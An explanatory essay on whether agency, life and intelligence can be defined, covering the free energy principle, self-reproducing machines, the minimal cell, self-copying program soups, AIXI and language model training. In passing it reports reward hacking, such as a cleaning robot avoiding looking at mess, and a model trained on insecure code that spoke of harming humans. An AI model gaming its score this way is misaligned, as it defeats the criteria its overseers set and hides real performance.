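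Someone still has to choose that boundary and when to measure viability. Entropy is also an imperfect stand-in for being alive. A frozen bacterium is in a narrower range of states than a swimming one, so by this measure freezing might improve its viability.

Damian Sowinski and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, avoided that problem in 2023 by measuring viability as expected lifetime. They simulated a forager that used a sensor to find food, then added noise to the sensor. The forager lived about as long as before until the noise passed a threshold, after which its lifetime dropped sharply. So it had been collecting more information than it needed, and the threshold shows roughly how much it could do without. Sowinski and others have since applied the theory to Daisyworld, a simple model of a planet whose flowers affect its temperature.

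### The free energy principle

In these examples, a system may or may not have useful knowledge, and an experiment can show which. The neuroscientist Karl Friston makes a more sweeping claim with his *free energy principle*, which began as a theory of the brain and which he later extended to anything that keeps a boundary between itself and its surroundings.

The boundary he has in mind is statistical, and he calls it a Markov blanket. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside. A cell's membrane might be one, if everything outside affects the interior only through the membrane. Friston's claim is that if such a system stays within its usual range of states, it will behave as though it held beliefs about the outside and acted to avoid surprises. More exactly, it will appear to minimise this quantity:

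free energy = −log₂ p(s) + D

Here p(s) is the probability of the system's present sensation s for a system of its kind. D, which is never negative, measures how far the system's beliefs are from those Bayes' rule would give. Suppose a lizard feels a chill that lizards feel 1% of the time. The first term is then 6.6 bits. If the lizard's beliefs about the cause are somewhat off, D might be 0.5 bits, for a total of 7.1. The lizard can reduce D by correcting its beliefs, and the first term by moving into the sun.

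One objection to Friston's account is that it covers too much. A rock, for example, has a surface and stays within its usual range of states. Baltieri and colleagues, citing work led by Jelle Bruineberg, note that without further constraints, everything might be a system in Friston's sense. Bruineberg and his co-authors also argued that a Markov blanket starts out as a feature of a statistical model, and that Friston's followers treat it as a physical boundary without showing that it is one.

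Friston usually answers the charge of triviality by comparing the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics. Nobody refutes least action directly, and physicists judge it by the models they build with it. This is a fair defence of the free energy principle as a way of writing models. But if the principle applies equally to a rock, a builder can't use it to work out which properties to add to make the rock alive.

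Other critics question the derivation. Martin Biehl and two colleagues reported in 2021 that some steps in an early version of the argument don't hold in general. Friston and his co-authors replied that the observations concerned that early version, and used them to specify which influences between parts of a system the argument has to restrict.

In 2022, Miguel Aguilera and colleagues examined the simplest systems they could, those described by linear equations with random noise. They found that the required conditions held only for a narrow range of settings, which excluded most systems in which sensing works differently from acting, as it does in living things. They also found that a central step wrongly equated the change in a system's average state with the average of its changes. Defenders answered that real systems have very many parts, each connected to only a few others, so blankets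 should be common in them, at least approximately. That is plausible, but it doesn't by itself fix the step about averages.

Baltieri and colleagues see an advantage in the principle because it can treat a society, a person and a single cell as agents at the same time. With most other accounts, the observer has to choose one scale.

### Whether only living things can be agents

If a room is at 10°C and the thermostat does nothing, we would say the thermostat has failed, because we wanted a warm room. This failure does the thermostat no harm, whereas a bacterium that fails to find sugar falls apart.

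In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde built a definition of agency on this difference. They set three conditions for an agent. It must distinguish itself from its surroundings by its own activity, so that nobody else has to draw the boundary. It must be the source of its interactions and not merely undergo them. And it must regulate those interactions according to a norm that comes from its own need to keep going. Sugar, for example, is good for the bacterium because the processes that make up the bacterium would stop without it.

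The definition explains whose goal a system pursues, which measures of goal-directedness leave out. The metal ball that someone steers with a hidden magnet doesn't meet the definition because its path doesn't affect whether it continues to exist. The definition doesn't mention carbon, cells or reproduction, so it leaves open whether someone could build an agent that meets it.

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, combines two of the biologist Stuart Kauffman's definitions into a stricter one, under which an autonomous agent must make the substances it needs, capture energy to do work, and be able to reproduce. Hossaini argues that free agency has so far appeared only in living things, but that a machine could acquire it without any intelligence if it sought its own energy and built its own replacements. He therefore proposes that engineering standards restrict machines from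 harvesting energy directly from their surroundings. Requiring reproduction raises an old problem, because it would deny agency to mules, which act on their own but are almost always sterile.

Others think that no program could be an agent, however well it behaved. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) argues this from how computers and living bodies handle heat and noise. Engineers design transistors so that small random fluctuations don't ruin the computation, whereas a living body uses such fluctuations to generate its own movement. In Kiefer's view, desires are part of this physical process, so a digital simulation of an organism can encode knowledge but can't want anything.

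He offers some evidence from reward hacking, in which a program gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a cleaning robot might avoid looking at messy rooms. He thinks we should expect this from systems without motives of their own. But Wade's cannibal beetles did much the same thing, and they were alive. The simpler explanation is that any search will exploit a badly chosen criterion.

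Kiefer's account of life is also very broad. He treats a fire as a minimal living thing, because once lit it keeps itself going. He acknowledges that this account seems to exclude nothing, since every physical system, including a computer, has some fluctuations of its own. He answers that a computer contains no coherent agent at the scale where people attribute intelligence to it. That may be true, but showing it requires a test for coherent agents that doesn't assume the answer.

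The biologist Johannes Jaeger has also argued that algorithms only imitate agency. In his view, an organism must first work out which features of an open-ended world matter to it, whereas an algorithm needs a problem that someone has already defined. His description of algorithms fits a thermostat well, but is less obviously true of a program that has to discover both the controls and the aim of an unfamiliar game. Even then, people chose the score used to train the program.

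### Self-maintenance without life, and goals without self-maintenance

Some systems maintain themselves to some extent without being alive, which challenges the link between agency and life. Around 1950, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small robots designed to head for a lit hutch and recharge when their batteries ran low. Such a robot regulates its behaviour to keep itself running, which is part of what Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require for agency.

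They could answer that the robot isn't at risk. If its battery runs out, someone can recharge it a week later, but a bacterium that starves to death can't be revived. Baltieri and colleagues, following earlier work by Di Paolo, define autonomy as a self-sustaining process under precarious conditions. But some bacteria form spores that can lie dormant for years and then revive, and dormancy doesn't seem to show that they were never agents. A better answer is that the robot doesn't produce its own parts. The simulated cell from 1974 does produce most of its parts and can die, so if simulations count, the definition's defenders need another reason to exclude it.

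A chess program, by contrast, does nothing to stay in existence, and deleting it after a win doesn't undo the win. It is strongly goal-directed by the measures based on prediction, but it isn't an agent by the 2009 definition.

Both verdicts are useful. We can predict what the chess program will do next without knowing where its goal came from. But to work out what it would pursue if its makers stopped setting goals, we need the account based on self-maintenance, which suggests that it would pursue nothing.

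### Biologists argue about agency

Biologists disagree about whether the concept of agency is useful even for studying organisms. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* describes the recent argument. In a 2025 critique, James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne called biological agency "a concept without a research program". They think it either renames things that biologists already study or adds a vague power that explains nothing, as "vital force" did in the eighteenth century. Saying that an organism did something "because of its agency" is circular if agency just means the capacity to do such things.

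Sonia Sultan, one of the researchers they had criticized, replied that they had misunderstood her work. She doesn't attribute conscious wishes to plants, and she regards the claim that agency is widespread as a testable hypothesis. In 2022 she, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh had defined agency as a system's capacity to take part in its own persistence and function by regulating its structures and activities in response to the conditions it encounters.

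This definition at least refers to things an experimenter could observe. But it also covers a boiler that cuts its burner before it overheats, because the boiler regulates its own activity and so helps itself persist. Quanta's version adds "living" before "system", which excludes the boiler, but then we can't use agency to explain what makes something alive.

The philosopher Samir Okasha similarly complains that "agency" is often just a grander name for an organism's ability to respond differently in different conditions. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell thinks agency is more than that, because organisms act for reasons of their own. He doesn't want a strict definition, since he thinks agency comes in kinds and degrees.

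The Quanta essay sides cautiously with Mitchell, using the example of a hare fleeing a fox. No gene makes the hare dart left, and it had no goal of escaping this fox until the fox appeared. Both points are true, but a chess program also acquires the goal of escaping check only when its opponent puts it in check. In each case, a new, short-term goal serves an older one. DiFrisco would say that natural selection supplied the hare's older goal, much as programmers supplied the program's. The hare still differs from the program because it stops existing if it fails.

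DiFrisco and Gawne are right that a label isn't an explanation, and Mitchell's colleague Henry Potter accepts that the field needs ways to measure agency. Some candidate tests already exist. An experimenter can scramble what an organism senses and see whether it dies sooner, or change the effects of its actions and see whether it adapts. DiFrisco suggests that only an organism's reports of its thoughts could show that it devises its own goals. These tests don't need such reports and don't show where the goals came from, but they would give the concept of agency a use in experiments.

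Levin, in *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, rejects the attempt to divide organisms from machines. He asks what evolution can do by trial and error that engineers couldn't do with the same methods and some planning. He also asks how we would classify a creature that was half human cells and half circuitry. He judges whether the words "machine" and "agent" fit a system, like his claims about minds, by which tools work on it, and thinks that both words can fit the same system.

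Simple versions of such mixtures already exist. Harpreet Sareen and a colleague put a potted plant on robotic wheels so that it could move towards the light it needs. If we draw the boundary around both plant and machine, the combination regulates its surroundings in a way that keeps part of it alive, which comes close to the 2009 definition. If the plant were replaced with a plastic one and the machinery still worked, the robot might drive to the same sunny spots, but no part of it would need the light to live.

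## What has been built with these definitions and without them

Harpreet Sareen put a plant on wheels without needing a definition of agency. Other builders have started from an exact specification, and a few people have written specifications that nobody can build. Comparing their results is a practical way to find out what a definition is useful for.

### A machine that builds a copy of itself

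In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could reproduce the way living things do. Living things make offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations their descendants have become more complicated. This is puzzling because a factory machine is more complicated than the parts it makes, so it seems obvious that complexity must fall whenever one thing makes another.

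John von Neumann specified one ability without trying to define life. A machine surrounded by loose parts should be able to assemble some of them into another machine like itself. The result depends on what counts as a part. If each part can already do what a whole organism does, there is no problem left to solve, and if the parts are atoms, the designer has to deal with too much physics. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, quotes his conclusion that the parts should be "neither too large nor too small" and that common sense has to settle the choice.

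The design has three working units and a tape. The constructor reads a description on the tape and builds whatever it describes. The copier duplicates any tape without interpreting it, and the controller makes the other two act in the right order. The tape describes all three units. To reproduce, the machine goes through these steps:

1. The copier duplicates the tape.
2. The constructor reads one copy and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
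3. The controller gives another copy to the new machine and starts it.

In the version in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, the copier makes three copies, because it destroys the original and the constructor destroys the copy it reads. The parent keeps the third copy, so it can reproduce again.

The machine uses the description twice, first as instructions for the constructor and then as a tape for the copier to duplicate. The constructor alone could never finish, because it would also have to build the tape from a description. If a machine has 1,000 parts and each takes 10 symbols to describe, its tape is 10,000 symbols long. Describing those symbols would take another 100,000, describing those would take a million more, and so on. The copier avoids this because it can duplicate a tape without a description of it.

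This also makes evolution possible. If the copier makes a mistake, the constructor in the next generation builds from the altered description, and the copier passes the alteration on. Damage to the machine itself isn't inherited. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, copying it when they divide and reading it to make proteins. Von Neumann worked out this design before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

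Von Neumann then started to design such a machine in full detail, on a grid like the Game of Life but with 29 possible states for each cell instead of two. He died in 1957 before he could finish. The first complete version dates from 1994, and Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes how he and Renato Nobili made it. They changed the rules of the grid slightly so that signals could cross each other, which made the machine smaller. The machine reads its tape several times, first to find where the new tape should go, then to measure the tape's length, then to copy it, and finally to build the new machine. A five-digit marker on the tape triggers the switch from one task to the next.

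The body of this machine takes up 6,329 cells and its tape 145,315. One reproduction takes about 63 billion steps, or two years at a thousand steps a second, so its makers published the design without having watched it finish. A faster simulation method, available since 2008, completes a reproduction in minutes. Also in 2008, William Buckley published self-reproducing machines that work under von Neumann's original 29-state rules.

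An exact specification let von Neumann work out how a self-reproducing machine must be organised, decades before any computer could run it, but the resulting machines aren't robust. Pesavento calls them poor models of living beings because they are rigidly deterministic and can't tolerate faults. Most small changes break them, so in practice they hardly evolve. They also don't repair themselves, so they aren't autopoietic even though they reproduce, whereas a mule is autopoietic but sterile.

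Von Neumann didn't know the simplest organisation that would let a machine reproduce itself. He guessed that a machine needed millions of parts to make something as complicated as itself, and he specified one that can build any machine it has a description of. That ability is sufficient for self-reproduction, but Christopher Langton showed in 1984 that it isn't necessary. He made a small loop of cells that copies itself but can't build anything else.

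### A cell with as few genes as possible

Nobody had a comparable specification for a living cell when Clyde Hutchison and colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute tried to make a cell with only the genes it needs, in work they reported in 2016. Their first design, based on existing knowledge of molecular biology and limited data on which genes a cell can lose, didn't produce a living cell.

The researchers had more success with trial and error. They started with a synthetic version of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats, and disrupted its 901 genes by inserting pieces of DNA at random places. If cells with a disrupted gene still grew well, the gene was a candidate for removal. Better data of this kind revealed many genes that a cell can survive without but needs in order to grow at a reasonable rate. The first design had left out too many of these genes.

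Testing one gene at a time can also mislead. A cell may survive the loss of either of two genes but not of both, so a researcher who removed each in turn could conclude that it needs neither. Hutchison and colleagues needed three rounds of designing, building and testing to reach JCVI-syn3.0, which has 473 genes, 438 for proteins and 35 for RNA.

At the time, researchers could not assign a specific function to 149 of these genes. *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life’s Mechanism* gives the share as 31.5%, so the common claim that a third of the genes had unknown functions is roughly right. But researchers knew something about many of them, such as the general type of reaction the gene's protein takes part in. According to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*, 79 genes couldn't be placed even in a broad category.

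Researchers have since explained several dozen of them. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues, August 2026) examined 56 proteins that still had no informative label. It compared their sequences and predicted shapes with those of known proteins, and proposed functions for about a quarter of them. About forty, or nearly a tenth of the cell's proteins, still lack even a proposed function.

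Other counts are more optimistic. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* reports that researchers have annotated all 452 proteins of JCVI-syn3A, a slightly larger successor. The counts probably differ because "annotation" can mean anything from a tested function to a guess based on a protein's shape. Most of the functions that Mushegian and colleagues propose are also predictions that experiments have yet to confirm.

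Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, suggested looking for the missing functions as an engineer would, by asking what jobs a cell has to do and which genes might do them. One such job is dealing with damaged molecules, the useless or poisonous by-products of chemical reactions that go wrong. *Metabolite Damage and Damage Control in a Minimal Genome* concludes that systems for repairing or preventing this damage are essential to life, based on the genes the minimal cell kept. The word "self-sustaining" in NASA's definition covers such repair in principle, but a designer would not have known from that word to include it.

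The finished cell divided about every three hours, compared with one hour for the natural bacterium, and often grew into long filaments. JCVI-syn3A, which restores 19 of the deleted genes, divides about every two hours. Neither cell is minimal in an absolute sense, because the genes they need depend on the broth they live in, and theirs supplies many substances they can't make.

Hutchison and colleagues didn't need a definition of life because living cells form colonies in a dish, which made success easy to recognise. They also started with a working cell and removed genes from it, which is much easier than designing a cell from nothing and didn't require them to understand the genes they left in. A 2024 article on another small bacterium, *Mesoplasma florum*, still describes the rules of genome design as poorly understood and most synthetic genome projects as trial and error.

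Researchers learned much of what they know about JCVI-syn3A after it was built, as happened with steam engines. They have used it to make a computer model of a whole cell, which follows the cell's chemistry through a cycle of growth and generally agrees with experiments. A natural bacterium with thousands of genes would be much harder to model this way.

### Programs that start copying themselves

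Von Neumann designed a self-reproducing machine, and Hutchison's group pared down a natural one. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) instead filled a computer's memory with random programs and waited to see whether any would start copying themselves.

The "soup" contains 131,072 programs, each 64 bytes long. A byte can have 256 values, of which ten are instructions in an extended version of Brainfuck, a deliberately tiny programming language. The instructions can move two pointers along the memory, add or subtract 1, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and repeat a loop. In each round, or epoch, the computer picks pairs of programs at random, joins each pair end to end and runs the result as a single 128-byte program. It then splits the result in two and returns both halves to the soup. A program can overwrite itself or its partner while it runs,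 but nothing rewards it for doing so.

A loop such as `[{.>]` can do the copying. It moves the writing pointer one place left, copies a byte, moves the reading pointer one place right and repeats. The copy comes out backwards at the far end of the partner. In the example from Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, the reversed copy is identical to the original because the whole program is a palindrome.

To detect a takeover without reading every program, they measure how varied the individual bytes are, in bits per byte, and subtract the number of bits per byte the soup takes up after compression. In random noise, the difference is near zero. If the soup consists of copies of one program with 64 different bytes, the first number is 6 and the second is close to zero, so the difference is nearly 6. They count a difference of at least 1 as a takeover. Anyone can run this test with ordinary compression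 software, but it only detects repetition and would give the same result for copies of a program that does nothing.

They ran each of the following versions 1,000 times. By default, each byte also had a 0.024% chance of changing at random.

| Version | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 16,000 | 40% |
| No random changes, and a fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
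| Default, stopped early | 128 | 0.3% |
| One hand-written self-copying program added | 128 | 22% |

The first random programs probably didn't usually include one that could copy itself. In the short runs, such a program took over in about a fifth of the soups that started with one, but in only 3 of the 1,000 that didn't. The runs without random changes show that programs can produce a self-copier just by running and overwriting each other.

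Whether self-copiers emerge depends heavily on the language. In a version of another language, Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and self-copiers took over almost every soup within 1,000 epochs. SUBLEQ has only one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and may then jump elsewhere. The shortest self-copier the researchers could write in it took 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version. Neither version produced a self-copier in billions of program runs, although one that the researchers inserted often took over. The chance that 25 random bytes match a particular string is 1 in 2²⁰⁰. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suspect that the length of the shortest self-copier is an important factor, but they have no general theory of which languages will produce self-copiers.

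Nobody designed the programs to copy themselves, but the language they run in was given a copy instruction. Von Neumann's warning about parts that are too large therefore applies here, most of all to the one-byte copier in Forth. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that in grids like von Neumann's, the rule for each cell is comparatively simple and the constructor lies in how the replicator arranges its cells. His machine therefore had to supply much more of the copying mechanism than these programs do.

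### Finding a self-copier and spreading it

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other, not from random changes. Two years later, some of the same researchers cast doubt on this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, point out that the original experiments detected a self-copier only after it had taken over. To find the first one, they wrote a program that tests each candidate. It runs the candidate next to random noise, then runs the result next to new noise, and so on five times. It repeats this in several separate trials and checks how many of the 64 bytes come out the same.

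They then counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before finding a self-copier.

| Source of the programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Soup with interaction | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 included among the instructions | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because it can place the two pointers exactly one program apart, so that they start at the same point in both halves. With this last mixture, random sampling took about a fiftieth as many tests as the soup. (Knierim and colleagues put the improvement at about 25 times, which seems to count interactions, each of which produces two programs to test.)

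Because comparing interaction with writing whole new programs at random may be unfair, another comparison started with random programs and gave each byte a 1 in 200 chance of changing before every test. Finding a self-copier this way took 950 million tests when all bytes were equally likely, but 1.9 million with the best mixture of bytes, which is still fewer than the soup needed. Random change is therefore fast when someone who knows what a self-copier needs has chosen the mixture.

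Random change alone can't produce a takeover, since a program that never runs alongside others can't overwrite them. When Knierim and colleagues also cancelled interactions that built up ever longer chains of copied pieces, self-copiers still appeared but no longer took over. The earlier runs without random changes still show that interaction alone can find a self-copier. Interaction seems necessary for spreading self-copiers, but it no longer seems an especially good way to find them.

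Whether these programs are alive depends on the definition. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues treat the takeover as the emergence of life in the soup, and Antikythera's *Glossary*, which accompanies Agüera y Arcas's book on intelligence, defines life as a kind of computation that modifies itself. NASA's definition excludes all software, including these programs. The experimenters didn't need to settle the question to run the soup or to discover that they had been partly wrong about why it worked.

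### AIXI, a complete definition that nobody can run

Hutter published the equation for AIXI in 2000. On each turn *t*, the agent takes an action *a* and receives an input *x*, which includes a reward *r*. If it runs until turn *m*, it chooses its next action by

a_t = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{x_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{x_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{x_m} (r_t + … + r_m) × ξ(x_1…x_m | a_1…a_m)

"Argmax" means the action that makes everything after it as large as possible. The last factor is a prediction:

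ξ(x_1…x_m | a_1…a_m) = Σ 2^(−length of q), over all programs q that turn a_1…a_m into x_1…x_m

AIXI considers every program that could be running its world and would have produced exactly the inputs it has received so far. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, as in the Legg-Hutter measure. AIXI uses these weighted programs to predict the rewards of every possible plan, including plans that depend on what happens along the way, and takes the first action of the best plan.

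Suppose only two programs fit the past. A 10-bit program predicts a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for the right, and a 12-bit program predicts the reverse. The first has four times the weight of the second, so the expected rewards are 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right. If this is the last turn, AIXI presses left. If another turn follows and left gave no reward, AIXI rules out the 10-bit program and presses right.

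In reality, infinitely many programs fit the past. A computer could run ever more of them in parallel, adding a program's weight to the total whenever it produced the right inputs. The total could only rise, but nobody could tell how much further it would rise, because a program that has printed nothing for a year may print the right inputs tomorrow. Another action could therefore always overtake the leading one later. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that this puts AIXI at a higher level of incomputability than any of the worlds it considers.

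In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and others built a program that approximates AIXI. It combines many simple predictors instead of all programs, and each predictor uses only a limited stretch of recent history. It samples some possible futures instead of working through every plan. The same program learned several small games, including noughts and crosses and a simplified poker, from experience without knowing the rules. In a version of Pac-Man that showed it only part of the maze, it learned to find food and avoid ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

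An equation that nobody can compute can evidently still suggest a working design. But this design's performance depended on the two substitutes, and the equation gives little guidance on how to choose them.

### An agent outside its world

AIXI is also defined as separate from its environment, a problem that more computing power would not solve. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think that the game is simulating her. The equation has a "max" for every future turn, so it assumes that AIXI will always be there to choose the best action. This is false for a real robot, because its computer is an object in the room and can overheat, lose power or have its program rewritten.

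The world may also contain other agents like AIXI. But AIXI considers only worlds that a computer could at least approximate from below, as in the running total above, and AIXI itself isn't in that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI therefore can't consider a world that contains a second AIXI.

The most direct fix is to have the agent predict its own actions in the same way as its inputs, using a single mixture of programs for the whole history. Wyeth and Hutter analysed this version, which they call joint AIXI, in one of the simplest possible worlds, where each input repeats the action just before it. AIXI's ordinary mixture learns this rule. For joint AIXI, they proved that there is a sequence of actions for which the total probability it gives to the inputs it receives shrinks towards zero, so on that sequence it never becomes reliably confident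 of the rule.

The failure is partly technical. The probabilities in the mixture add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. If we scale them up to add to 1, joint AIXI does learn any deterministic world of this kind. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to worlds with randomness. The failure also requires the worst possible sequence of actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose it.

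Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of a version that MIRI researchers published in 2015. It uses an imaginary device, called a reflective oracle, that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. When a definite answer would contradict itself, the device can answer at random. An agent with this device belongs to the same class as the worlds it considers, so it can reason about others like itself. A procedure can approximate this agent more closely the longer it runs. But the theory assumes unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how such an agent would treat the prospect of improving itself.

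In the most radical model that Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed in 2012, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the computer that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of an agent being part of the world, but they aren't convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

Von Neumann's machine doesn't have this difficulty. It is made of the same cells as everything around it, and its design includes how those cells change. Von Neumann could design it this way because he specified one task in a world whose rules he had chosen, while AIXI has to do well in every computable world.

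### Training a machine to predict text

In 1955 McCarthy and colleagues proposed a summer of research on what they called artificial intelligence. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The developers of large language models have since achieved much of what McCarthy's group wanted without producing such a description.

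They first train a network by hiding part of a text and having the network guess it. For most chatbots, the hidden part is whatever comes next, usually a word or a piece of one. The penalty for each guess is

penalty = −log₂ (probability the network gave to the correct word)

If the text "she put the kettle on the" continues with "stove" and the network gave that word a probability of 1/4, the penalty is 2 bits. A probability of 1/2 would reduce the penalty to 1 bit. The computer then adjusts each of the network's parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. After a very large number of these adjustments, developers train the network further on conversations and on tasks whose answers they can check.

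All of this is precise, and the penalty doesn't depend on how clever the network seems to anyone. But it measures prediction error, not intelligence. Agüera y Arcas might object that prediction and intelligence are closely related, since he defines intelligence as the ability to model, predict and influence one's future. Even if he is right, engineers who don't accept his definition can use the same method and get the same results.

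The results include systems such as GPT-6 Astra, which did very well at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. People can therefore build something that does many of the things we call intelligent without agreeing on a definition of intelligence. Natural selection had already built human brains without one. Building these systems still required precise measures of progress, as building the self-driving car did.

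Developers can train a model to a low penalty without being able to specify what it will do, because models with the same penalty can have many different abilities and faults. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted the final penalty of its model GPT-4 from much smaller models, using at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, but that some abilities remained hard to predict. In another case, researchers trained a model only to write insecure code, and it also spoke of harming humans.

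The makers of JCVI-syn3.0 chose every letter of its genome but did not know what a third of its genes did. Developers of language models are in much the same position. They can read every parameter of a model, but no parameter is labelled "honest" or "careful". To change such a trait, they usually have to train the model on new examples and then test it to find out what else has changed.

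## Whether a precise and general concept exists

Researchers built language models and the minimal cell without an agreed definition of intelligence or life. The right definitions may come later, as Carnot's theory came after the steam engine. But some researchers and philosophers suspect that intelligence, agency and life have no precise general definitions. Observers who start from different choices may reach different verdicts, minds may be too irregular for a compact theory, or the question may rest on a mistake.

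### Four choices behind a verdict

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that an observer can measure a system's agency only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of choices the observer makes before judging. They start from the 2009 definition by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde and split it into four requirements. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Judging whether a thermostat meets each requirement involves such a choice.

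If we draw the boundary around the box on the wall, the system's output is an electrical signal. If we draw it around the box and the heater together, the output is heat. Abel and colleagues cite a result by Nan Jiang, who showed that where we draw the boundary between agent and environment within a learning program can also change which policy is best.

An engineer can measure the gap between a chair and the floor, but some people think boundaries exist only in an observer's description. One reader argued this in the discussion under *We are confused about agency*, a post Wyeth published in February 2026. Another replied that the chair's molecules are bound to each other far more strongly than to the floor, so any sufficiently detailed description of the room will include the gap. The first reader answered that we know about the gap only through some model of the world. That is true, but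 it is equally true of everything else an engineer measures. A thermostat's boundary is harder to find, because a wire joins the box to the heater and neither is useful without the other.

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle dispute the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual system. If they are right, any boundary drawn around a single machine would be wrong.

Abel and colleagues use a causal test devised by Kenton and colleagues to decide whether a system is the source of its actions. The test's results depend on which variables the causal graph includes. If the only variables are a room's temperature and a thermostat's switch, the thermostat appears to turn the heater on by itself. If we add the resident's hand on the dial, the heater may have come on because she turned the dial up.

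The third choice is what counts as having a goal. Any behaviour fits some goal, even that of the broken thermostat that heats the house in July. A goal that values every outcome at zero fits all behaviour, because it makes no action better than any other. Observers therefore need an extra principle for picking out meaningful goals, such as preferring simple ones. But Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that simplicity isn't enough if the system may be irrational. A thermostat with the goal of reaching 20°C that always takes the best action behaves exactly like one with the goal of avoiding 20°C that always takes the worst, and the two descriptions are about equally short.

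Whether a thermostat adapts depends on the standard. Its output changes when the room cools, but it always follows the same rule. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so what matters is what it adapts to.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical. They leave an exact definition of a reference frame and a formal proof of the main claim to later work.

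"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" argues that agency depends on the frame because its requirements do, but this may not follow. Suppose that in one frame a rock has a goal but doesn't adapt, and in another it adapts but has no goal. Both requirements then depend on the frame, yet the rock isn't an agent in either. The paper also calls the choices that define a frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, since drawing one boundary around both a thermostat and a cat won't help predict the behaviour of either.

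### Relative but still exact

Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, and physicists don't consider it vague. If you walk forwards at 1 metre per second on a train that is moving at 30, your velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both figures are exact, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. Passengers and bystanders agree on some facts without converting, such as whether two trains will collide.

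Several quantities from earlier in this subject also depend on a choice, but not all of them come with such a good conversion rule.

| Quantity | What someone has to choose | How to convert between choices |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | The frame | Subtract the speed of the new frame |
| Temperature | Celsius or Fahrenheit | Multiply by 1.8 and add 32 |
| Utility | The zero and the unit | Multiply by a positive number and add a constant |
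| Kolmogorov complexity | The reference computer | No exact rule, but the difference can't exceed the length of a translation program |
| Score on ARC-AGI-3 | The harness | No known rule, so run the test again |
| Agency | Boundary, variables, goals, standard of adaptation | No known rule |

The two harnesses gave GPT-6 Astra very different scores, and nobody could have calculated one from the other.

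When we redraw a system's boundary, we can convert the description of its behaviour, but only in one direction. Suppose a thermostat switches on a 2-kilowatt heater when the room drops below 19°C. If we redraw the boundary to include the heater, we can work out that the larger system gives out 2 kilowatts below 19°C. But we can't work out the thermostat's behaviour from the larger system's, because the heater might be controlled by a second thermostat inside it. Even the conversion that works needs a full description of the part we are adding, whereas converting a velocity between reference frames needs only one number, their relative velocity. It also converts only the policy, so we still have to judge whether the larger system is an agent.

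Judgements that all observers share might be more useful than a conversion rule. If a system counted as an agent in every reasonable frame, that verdict would be as good as an absolute one. This test requires a way to decide which frames are reasonable. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could supply a principle, by favouring frames that predict or explain well, but they don't claim to know which principles are defensible.

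A builder can mostly deal with frame dependence by stating the frame in her specification. If she specifies the boundary, the variables, the goal and the standard of adaptation, a colleague can check her answer and get the same one. Frame dependence is a bigger problem when people with different interests choose the frame. If a law restricted "agents", a company could try to avoid it by drawing the boundary around a neural network alone and leaving out the software that lets the network act.

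### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a different doubt by comparing intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a precise formula, mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Evolutionary fitness is roughly how well an organism's traits equip it to leave descendants. Biologists can hardly do without the concept, but they can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its traits. White fur helps a hare in snow but makes it easy to spot on bare ground, so the equation would have to cover the whole animal and its surroundings.

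Ngo suspected that intelligence is more like fitness than momentum, mainly because intelligence in people, animals and neural networks is so messy. He was explaining his view more than defending it, and he mentioned some evidence against it. People are good at many things that evolution never prepared them for, which suggests that intelligence follows some general principle. But an animal can also thrive in an environment its ancestors never met, and that doesn't give us a formula for fitness.

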